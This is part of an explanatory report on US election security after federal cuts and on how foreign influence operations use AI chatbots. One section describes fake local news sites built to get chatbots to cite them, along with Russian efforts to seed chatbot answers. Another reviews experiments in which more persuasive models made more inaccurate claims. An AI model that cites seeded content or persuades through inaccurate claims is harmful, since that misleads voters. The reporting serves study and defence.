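Penetration tests were among the easier services to replace because private security companies sell them. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said in August 2026 that his office expected to spend about $250,000 on the tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms*. He told NOTUS that private partners now ran Minnesota's tabletop exercises too.

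Some states relied on public agencies, universities and nonprofits instead. Georgia's emergency management agency scans and assesses election offices' systems, and officials in Florida and Michigan hold exercises with universities and nonprofits. Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections program, gave these examples to a forum of House Democrats in April (*Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, 2026). Some of the arrangements may be older than the federal cuts.

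He also testified that CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024. Testing a state's central systems does not cover a county's own network, so replacing all of those assessments would take many more purchases like Minnesota's.

Like West Virginia, the voting rights group All Voting Is Local hired former CISA employees, in its case to train election clerks in Michigan. Other former staff helped start the Election Security Exchange, which sends election officials free threat analysis in plain language. Some of CISA's expertise therefore survived, but it was spread among employers that each reached only some of the offices CISA had served.

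Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, objected that his state's taxpayers were paying twice, once to the federal government for this work and again to replace it. Without a major change, states and counties will bear most of the cost of better election security after the midterms, according to News From The States' *Incoming Democratic Congress fuels hope of more federal dollars for elections* (2026).

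### The EI-ISAC as a paid service

Election offices often got access to the EI-ISAC's alerts through its sister center for state and local governments, the MS-ISAC, which began charging on October 1, 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. Dues depend on an organization's size. A state can buy a membership that covers every public body in the state and includes a package of threat intelligence for elections. It can also cover only its own agencies, or leave counties and towns to pay for themselves.

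By February 2026, 16 states and territories had bought full membership or were close to doing so, and eight more states had paid to cover only their state agencies, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). About 3,000 individual organizations had also joined, though some may have nothing to do with elections. In April, Norden counted at least 13 states with statewide memberships.

Some contracts were also short. Kansas bought coverage through September 2026, according to Government Technology, so it had to renew about a month before the election to stay covered. Texas's membership was due to end on November 5, two days after the vote, Treon reports. Rumors about counting often spread after Election Day, so the membership could end while the state still needed it.

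MS-ISAC members were also paying for a smaller organization than the one they had used for free. NOTUS reports that staffing cuts had limited what the organization could do.

### Sharing between states

Besides phoning each other, state officials shared information in other informal ways. Adrian Fontes of Arizona described relying on a "ragtag team" of people who had done the work before. Vermont's secretary of state, Sarah Copeland Hanzas, told Sneed and colleagues that states were working out how to share what federal agencies used to support, "with some duct tape".

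States already had a more formal channel, the Joint Cybersecurity Operations Command Center, which North Dakota started and at least ten states had joined by August 2022. It lets state technology and security officials exchange threat intelligence without going through a national body. But it connects state governments, so a county clerk benefits only if a state official passes the warning on.

Geoff Hale, a former CISA election security official, asked whether Colorado and Texas could still learn from an attack on systems in Ohio. If the attack came from a particular internet address, other states could block it as soon as they heard. Officials can pass on one warning by phone, but they can't check thousands of networks for the same address that way. The EI-ISAC's shared monitoring could do that for its members, but it covered less of the country as member offices left.

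### A large state and a small county

California is an example of what a large state could buy. Its statewide membership includes threat intelligence, virtual briefings and access to a 24-hour security operations center, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. It also covers help after a break-in, but only "as resources allow".

Lincoln County, in rural Washington State, had a harder time even with free help. Criminals hit the county with ransomware after the 2020 election, and its Albert network sensor failed to recognize the attack. Recovery took months. County commissioner Rob Coffman began looking into the Center for Internet Security, which operates the sensors, and found what he took to be left-wing ties among its donors. The county disconnected its sensor in late 2021, and neighboring Ferry County did the same a few months later, according to The Spokesman-Review's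 *Ahead of election, Lincoln and Ferry counties resist urging* (2022).

After the federal cuts, Washington's secretary of state agreed to pay for MS-ISAC membership for every county. The EI-ISAC had classified 15 of the state's 39 counties as "cyber-underserved", meaning they lacked the money, staff or equipment to defend themselves, Newstalk 870 reports. State money can cover the cost for such counties, but a county that distrusts the operator and has unplugged its sensor can still refuse to reconnect it.

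Wisconsin has 1,850 municipal clerks who help run elections, many of them in tiny towns. About a third still used consumer email services such as Gmail for election business, according to Votebeat's *Hundreds of Wisconsin election offices not using cybersecurity best practices* (2026). All of them worked in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents. A Gmail address is easier to imitate convincingly than a government one, so these accounts could help someone spread false voting information as well as break into an office.

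The email problem is much older than the federal cuts. But a town that hasn't moved its clerk off Gmail is unlikely to hire a company to test its network. One exception is Lac du Flambeau, a town of 3,500 people whose clerk, Susan Schoonover, is also a programmer. The town used a grant to give its staff government email addresses.

### What local officials told the Brennan Center

The best numbers on local offices come from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The center invited 8,760 local election officials to answer online between January 27 and February 26, 2026, and 834 did. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, and gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

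Three-quarters of the officials said their state or local government had not given them extra resources to make up for the federal cuts. Only 6 percent said the state and local response had fully made up for the losses, according to Norden. More than one in five had a budget request turned down. Satisfaction with federal support fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 45 percent, a smaller drop than the scale of the cuts might suggest, perhaps because many small offices had never used much federal help.

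Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials replied, and the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that worried officials may have been more likely to respond. The survey also closed before most of the year's spending on the midterms. Still, these problems would have to be very large for the true share to be a majority rather than 6 percent.

Simon, a secretary of state, told NOTUS that states had found ways to replace almost all of the lost services. His account and the local officials' survey answers could both be right if states mainly protected their own systems and left local offices to manage as before.

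### Officials who said they were ready

Several Republicans were confident. Brad Raffensperger told NOTUS that Georgia was prepared to run secure and accurate elections, though he regretted losing the federal briefings. Denny Hoskins of Missouri was not at all concerned about the lack of support. He said hackers tried to get into his office's files every day, and he trusted the Trump administration to help with any attack.

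Simon, a Democrat, agreed that states were far better prepared than in 2016. John Cohen of the Center for Internet Security told CBN News that the sheriff, police chief, emergency manager and election staff were working together in all but a very few places. This fits the Brennan Center's survey, in which 89 percent of officials planned to coordinate with at least one other agency and 80 percent with law enforcement.

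Election officials have reasons to sound confident in public, since admitting a weakness could alarm voters and attract attackers. But their claim was mostly that they could keep voting systems running, not that they could recognize foreign influence operations.

### What a company can see

A social network can see when someone opened an account, which devices and internet addresses that person uses, what the account posts and who pays for its advertisements. When fifty accounts post the same sentence within a minute, the company can look for a common owner. An AI company sees different evidence, mainly the prompts its users type and the text or images they get back. It may see users planning an operation before any of it appears online.

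Neither can normally see who ordered an operation or who originally funded it, and each loses track of operators who move to a rival's service. Operators sometimes expose their own work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned about activity far beyond its own service because the user pasted in those reports, which a more careful operator would not have done.

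Government tips used to connect these partial views, as when the FBI helped a company find the Iranian video in 2020. Sneed and colleagues report that election officials also helped the government understand what the Iranians were doing in that case by sharing information with CISA and the FBI.

Meta and Pinterest confirmed in 2023 that federal contact had stopped, according to the Press Herald's *U.S. stops helping Big Tech spot foreign meddling amid GOP legal threats* (2023). Meta complained publicly that November, writing that sharing information with governments had "proven critical" to catching foreign interference early, according to Lawfare. Meta stood to benefit if the tips resumed, but it was also well placed to judge how useful they had been.

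### How companies prepared for the midterms

OpenAI opened an election center on October 29. Myers reports that more than a dozen people worked around the clock in San Francisco, with a second team in Washington and scores of staff involved overall. When the team found someone using ChatGPT to prepare fake posts for a social network, it told that network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, set up an election "war room" for the first time, with analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had already described software that flags suspicious use and a team that investigates it.

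Meta and Google mostly continued what they had done before. Meta (2026) promised to run its Election Operations Center again and to block new political ads in the final week of the campaign. It also reported removing 200 networks of fake accounts since 2017, but did not say how many removals began with a government tip. According to Richardson (2026), Google's trust and safety team and its threat intelligence group watched for coordinated campaigns.

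These promises came after years of cuts. Myers reports that Meta and other social networks had shrunk the teams that policed false election content, under pressure from Republicans and later from the Trump administration. AI companies were adding investigators after the social networks, where most people would see the fakes, had let many go. Some expertise moved to the AI companies. Ben Nimmo, who announced the 2023 break in federal tips as Meta's head of threat intelligence, was OpenAI's chief investigator by 2026.

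Microsoft and X said much less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that only those three companies had published plans for generative AI in the midterms by June 10. The count should arguably include Meta, whose February plan included labels for AI-made content. In March, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, including Microsoft and X's sister company xAI, asking them to do more against deepfakes because of the "abrupt pullback in federal resources", according to MeriTalk's *Warner Urges Tech Firms to Crack Down on Election Deepfakes*. Companies can act without announcing it, so the lack of published plans is weak evidence about what Microsoft and X were doing.

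Companies also began offering help directly to election offices. CISA used to bring Microsoft and Facebook to meet election officials and share intelligence about foreign interference, according to Votebeat. In 2026 OpenAI itself approached the national associations of secretaries of state and election directors. It offered state election authorities and makers of voting systems free access to models that can find security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google offered election websites free protection against attempts to knock them offline. This help was useful to offices with the staff to use it, but it mostly dealt with hacking.

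None of the companies' midterm plans mentions receiving tips from a federal agency. Google wrote that it shares its findings with government officials, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Neither statement shows that the government shared information in return, and DiMolfetta's sources said cooperation with industry was weakening.

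The companies may also have had political reasons to say little. Bernard points out that conservatives were already accusing AI companies of bias, and that Trump had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail over a donation to support election offices in 2020. A company that still had a good contact at the FBI might not want to say so publicly.

### Researchers outside the companies

Academic and commercial trackers, such as Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University, can follow an operation from one platform to another, which a single company usually can't. But trackers work mainly from public posts and can't see who registered an account, the prompts behind a fake article, or private messages.

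Social networks had relied on these researchers for some of their leads. By 2023, researchers were warning that lawsuits, demands from Congress and online attacks were discouraging the work, according to the Press Herald. The State Department closures also removed a source of grants for outside groups such as NewsGuard. It is hard to tell how much the field lost, or how many operations went unnoticed as a result.

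The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) recommends that companies regularly publish reports on the operations they find, including each operation's scale. Researchers could then search other platforms for the same network. But no federal agency can rely on these reports because, as the center acknowledges, the companies' work is voluntary.

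### What states and companies could not buy

Simon said intelligence briefings were not something "we can just go to a store and buy". Raffensperger counted 30 federal threat briefings for Georgia in 2020 and none in 2026. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, also wanted the briefings on foreign adversaries back, although she said the cuts had broken her trust in federal officials.

States can buy tests and exercises, and they can alert each other to a malicious internet address within minutes. Companies can share lists of fake accounts with their rivals. But no state or company can lawfully spy on a foreign government, so none of them can find out directly who ordered an operation. Hiring former CISA staff doesn't solve this, because they know how to interpret warnings but no longer receive new ones.

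Election officials also learn from successive briefings, over months, which foreign groups are active and what they usually try. Hale estimated that by July 2026 they had missed 14 to 18 months of that information.

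## What does AI make cheaper or easier for a foreign influence operation?

AI has made it much cheaper for a foreign influence operation to write, translate and polish text, and somewhat easier to invent personas and report to superiors. It has helped less with finding an audience that trusts the operators, which still takes money and people, sometimes including people who don't know who they are working for.

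Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies describing users they caught. It misses operators who run their own models, and it probably includes more careless operators than careful ones. It is therefore good evidence of how operators have used AI, but a poor basis for estimating how many do.

### A Russian think tank and seven Iranian journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, six days before DiMolfetta's article, describes two operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

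The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, worked in Latin America and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed head, "Mia Clark", was a fake persona, but its employees were real. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators hired and paid researchers, and that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center. OpenAI concluded that the local staff did not know they were working for Russians.

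In the operation's widest-reaching hoax, the operators posed as education officials in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an NPR story.

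The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the work looked like a hired contractor's but could not identify one.

Neither the Russian nor the Iranian operation was aimed mainly at the midterms, though some of the Iranian material dealt with American politics. OpenAI judged that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

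### How OpenAI rated them

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content travels beyond the accounts the operators control. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

| Category | What has to happen | Operation that OpenAI put there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content stays on one platform, and no outside community picks it up | A China-linked campaign against OpenAI itself |
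| 2 | Content appears on several platforms without spreading further, or spreads further on one | The Iranian operation's social media comments |
| 3 | Content appears on several platforms and reaches real users there | The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank |
| 4 | Content gets into mainstream media | The Iranian operation's articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
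| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

OpenAI had never before given a score of 5 to an operation it disrupted. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2. The score of 4 was also high by that standard, but OpenAI did not call it a first. Placing articles in real outlets was not new either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that had already done so in Latin America.

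A comment from one prominent politician can be enough for a rating of 5, so a high rating doesn't mean that an operation changed many minds. It also doesn't mean that AI was responsible. Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

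Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives the Iranian ratings separately, and they fit the same pattern. The comments, which were the easiest to mass-produce with AI, got a 2. The articles got a 4 because editors and website owners gave them an audience.

### Choosing audiences and building personas

Senator Mark Warner said AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations, identify target audiences and make their meddling more effective, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. This is plausible, since a chatbot can summarize the grievances of almost any group in seconds, but there are few public examples. The clearest is the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister that ChatGPT refused to help plan. Related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation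 and scam networks*, so one company's refusal may hinder an operator very little.

Planning also takes judgment. The Bandera hoax depended on knowing that Poles and Ukrainian nationalists remember Bandera differently. A model could easily have supplied that fact, but somebody had to think of using it in a hoax aimed at schools in Peru.

AI's help with personas is better documented. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. One employee running thirty accounts tends to make them all sound alike, but a model can give each persona its own writing style.

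A persona also needs an account, and AI doesn't hide where the account's owner is. *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, in the Italian newspaper Il Tempo, describes one of the Iranian journalist personas, "Ervin B. Hoskins", as a supposed American freelance writer with profiles on several platforms. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the platform's transparency settings showed that the accounts of at least one of the seven personas were based in Iran.

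The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel, but in August 2026 OpenAI described it as the core of a Russian operation, according to Fortune (2026). The institute's website used real people's names, presenting an Australian professor of food chemistry, with her photograph, as a migration expert. Misusing a scholar's identity this way doesn't require AI, but the scholar may eventually find out.

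### Writing and translating

AI helps most at this stage. In 2025, a Chinese operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. The operation often generated both a post and its replies to simulate a conversation, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

Awkward language used to be one of the better clues to a foreign author. The Burke Institute's website, whose articles did not come from ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so somebody had probably machine-translated the text from a Slavic language. For their social media posts, the same operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence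 campaign from Russia* (2026).

Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians work but also gave them prose that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have found that much harder a few years earlier.

The best measurement of what AI does for a propaganda site comes from an earlier case, DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from other publications until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared the site's output before and after the switch, and found that it published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the switch. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the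 earlier ones.

A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as extra staff or a busier news season. The survey also measured how people reacted to an article they were given, and most of them would never have found the site on their own. Still, the site apparently produced more without a drop in quality, although higher output usually lowers quality.

DCWeekly also got its text for free before it adopted AI. With the model, its operators could produce articles that a search for copied sentences would miss, and slant them however they liked. Not every operation has stopped copying. In a sample of 36 articles that the Burke Institute's website linked to its experts, published between September 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

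### What 1,000 posts a day would cost

Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts a day of about 40 words each. If a writer needs three minutes for each post, the day's work takes 50 hours, or six to seven full-time employees. At $5 an hour, the labor costs $250 a day.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. The day's posts come to about 55,000 tokens, and 300 tokens of instructions for each post add another 300,000. If a capable model costs $5 per million tokens of instructions and $25 per million of output, the posts cost just under $3. Prices differ a lot between models, but even at ten times these rates the bill would be less than an eighth of the writers' wages.

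The operation would probably want someone to check the posts. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take a little over four hours and cost about $21, seven times as much as the model. Over a year, the writers would cost about $91,000, while the model and its checker would cost about $9,000.

A government would hardly notice the saving from AI. US prosecutors alleged in 2018 that the Russian project behind the Internet Research Agency's fake posts had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016. The saving matters more to a small contractor, or to an operation that can't find enough people who write natural English.

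Other costs stay about where they were:

- **Accounts.** If each account posts ten times a day, the operation needs 100 of them. Each one needs an email address or phone number and a connection that hides its location, and the operators have to replace it when a platform removes it.
- **Reach.** A new account has no followers. The operators can pay for advertising, buy or steal established accounts, or spend months building an audience.
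- **Credibility.** Two local researchers paid $500 a month each would cost $12,000 a year, more than ten times the model's bill.

### Audio and video

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI*, a summary of NBC News reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes some of the recordings. In one set, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Another recording circulated during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

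AI's contribution to the sound is less clear, because the operators could have used either a voice generator or an actor to read the script. Few Bolivians would know the voice of a water company employee, so an actor would have done just as well. Voice cloning is more useful for impersonating a well-known politician, because listeners can compare the fake with the real voice.

The same is true of much fake video. The Pennsylvania ballot video of 2024 apparently needed only a man, some printed envelopes and a camera. With AI, an operation can do without the man and the envelopes and make a version for another county in minutes. But it still needs a believable story and accounts that can get the video noticed.

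### Getting content in front of people

Nimmo had already said in 2024 that content is easy to produce but hard to distribute credibly, according to LAist's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. Later cases support him. Rybar, a Russian network, drafted and translated posts with ChatGPT, but Digital Watch reports that OpenAI attributed the network's impact largely to the reach and coordination of its accounts. The Burke Institute's promotional posts typically got few views. The Telegram channels connected with the operation did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, because they had built their own audiences.

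Bogus Bylines reached readers by placing articles in outlets that already had audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. AI made this easier by improving both the articles and the pitches. But the number of articles overstates how many editors the operation fooled, since it includes republished copies and posts that no editor saw. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, lets anyone post in its community section without staff review, so one of the fake journalists needed only to sign up.

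Dark Clark gained credibility by employing people. The Social Research Center looked like a working research group because it mostly was one, and its staff could interview local experts without having to pretend. A language model can write a report in the style of a think tank, but it can't supply the colleagues, contacts and reputation that a think tank has.

### Measuring results

Operators have to persuade whoever pays them that the work is succeeding, and they have been quick to use AI for this. Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. One Burke Institute operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on its Telegram channels.

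AI makes an operation's internal reports faster to write without making them more accurate. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in their target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to inflate results through misleading calculations. A superior who relied on such reports would have trouble telling which methods worked, so faster reporting could increase an operation's activity without improving its results.

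OpenAI also learned a good deal from the reports about operations it could otherwise see only in part. For example, it concluded that the Russians probably controlled the Social Research Center because they discussed salaries, hiring and firing in the reports. Linvill compared the operators to office workers who use AI to do less work, though in this case using it helped get them caught.

### Writing for chatbots instead of people

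An operation can also try to reach voters through chatbots. When someone asks about a recent event or a local candidate, a chatbot often searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds. An operator who publishes a page that closely matches the question may get that page's content into the answer. The text might also end up in the training data for later models, but that takes longer and is harder to trace.

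Somebody tried this before the midterms. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (October 15, 2026) reports that VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, found a network of fake local news sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". The firm first counted 37 sites in six states, then traced the network to at least 14 states and 460 pages.

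The sites made little attempt to interest human readers. They repeated hundreds of times, with small changes in wording, that a particular candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. They cited one another, which made each look better established. Many news organizations block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, but these sites specifically allowed them.

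Nobody has publicly shown that the network was foreign. VisionHeight did not attribute it to anyone, and an American campaign, consultant or marketing firm could have built it just as easily. There is also limited evidence that it worked. Most of VisionHeight's research concerned AI answers in Google search, but the firm confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited the network's "Tarheel State Report" as its first source for one answer. This shows that the method can work, but we don't know how often it does.

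There is stronger evidence that Russia has tried something similar, though researchers disagree about how well it works. CASM Technology, a research lab, found that Russian operators had deliberately targeted chatbots instead of traditional search engines. In almost 500 of 3,000 queries, the chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate. Demos, a British think tank, published the findings in July 2026, according to El Financiero.

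*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mostly because they find little else, and that deliberate targeting plays only a small part. In the paper's test of popular chatbots, only 5 percent of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The sites tended to appear when a question concerned something that few reliable sources had covered.

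The two studies used different questions and came out about a year apart, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Their explanations could both be true, because a sensible operator would target subjects that few other sources cover. Researchers could separate the two explanations by publishing similar harmless test pages on well-covered and poorly covered subjects and seeing which ones the chatbots cite. If the chatbots cited only the pages on poorly covered subjects, the shortage of other sources would be the main reason.

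If the problem is deliberate seeding, AI companies can identify the networks and exclude them from their search results. If it is a lack of other sources, a local newspaper or nonpartisan voter guide could fix much of it by publishing the candidates' positions where chatbots can read them. Races for local office and state courts are especially exposed, because there may be no other page that compares the candidates on an issue such as housing.

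## How much do these operations change what people believe or how they vote?

Foreign influence operations probably change very few votes by themselves. In experiments, people who discuss politics with an AI chatbot often move several points toward the side it argues for. Most of that effect fades within months, though, and a real operation would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Researchers have less evidence about how these operations affect trust in elections, where the damage may be greater.

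### Output, exposure, persuasion and votes

People who discuss influence operations often confuse four quantities. Output is what an operation publishes, and exposure is how many people see it. Persuasion is how much it changes what those people think. The effect on votes is how many of them then choose a different candidate or stay home.

An operation's output is easier to measure than its exposure, and persuasion is the hardest to measure. Investigators can count output only from the accounts they have found. Exposure is less certain because view counts include repeat views and bots, and don't show whether a viewer paid attention or could vote. To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare people who saw the content with similar people who didn't, but outside an experiment the two groups usually already differ in their politics.

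Effects on votes are the hardest to measure because ballots are secret, the effects are small, and many other things influence an election result. If a message moved half a percent of voters in an evenly divided race, a simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to detect that reliably by the usual statistical standards. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that US government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common foreign operations are and how they work.

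### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The best study of a real operation concerns the Internet Research Agency's posts during the 2016 campaign. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those by foreign operatives.

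By their estimate, Russian posts appeared in the feeds of about 32 million Americans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained none. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The posts mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump, and strong Republicans got about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did.

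Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

The paper's comparison of the top of that interval with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin needs some care. If 0.78 percent of Twitter users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates among Twitter users would have moved by about 1.6 points. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the gap in the whole electorate would have moved by roughly 0.3 points, well short of Trump's margin in Wisconsin. That shift could have exceeded his margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan, which was his closest win (the paper mistakenly says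 Wisconsin was), but Clinton also needed Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

This is fairly strong evidence that the tweets did not decide the election. It is weaker evidence about Russia's efforts as a whole, because the researchers did not study Facebook or the theft of Democratic Party data. They also could not assign exposure at random or tell which posts people read.

### What AI conversations do in experiments

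Early experiments on AI-written propaganda mostly tested whether a single text persuaded people about as well as one written by a human, a question that is now largely settled. For example, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI-written messages shifted attitudes in three experiments with 4,829 participants, even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

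More recent work tests persuasion through conversation instead of leaflets or fake articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average effect was about 9 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

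The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so fears about AI "microtargeting" seem exaggerated. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring, although it found none from interaction either.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, opinions moved by 16 points and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. They also paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that picked its most persuasive reply at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A foreign operation could therefore run its own persuasive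 chatbot, out of the AI companies' sight.

Voters' views of candidates are harder to change than their views on policy, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 election, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

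A shift of a few points may not change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale from Trump to Harris still prefers Trump. In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, says that about one in 25 American participants and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a change in how they intended to vote. Stated intentions are closer to votes than points on the scale are, but people don't always do what they tell a survey.

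The newest AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 text conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Its advantage seems to have come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

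They also tested behavior by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from voting, though. The researchers cite their earlier work in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behavior. The fact-heavy conversations that changed the most minds did less to get people to act.

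### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

The participants in these experiments were paid. In the 2026 experiments on policy issues, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would discuss politics with an unknown account for that long unpaid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people through ads on Meta. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, less than 1 percent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

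Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a foreign operative would hide this. But secrecy may not help much, because Chen and colleagues found that chatbots posing as human were about as persuasive as those that identified themselves as AI.

A participant in an experiment usually hears one argument and then answers questions about it, while a voter also sees campaign ads, news reports and posts from friends that may contradict it.

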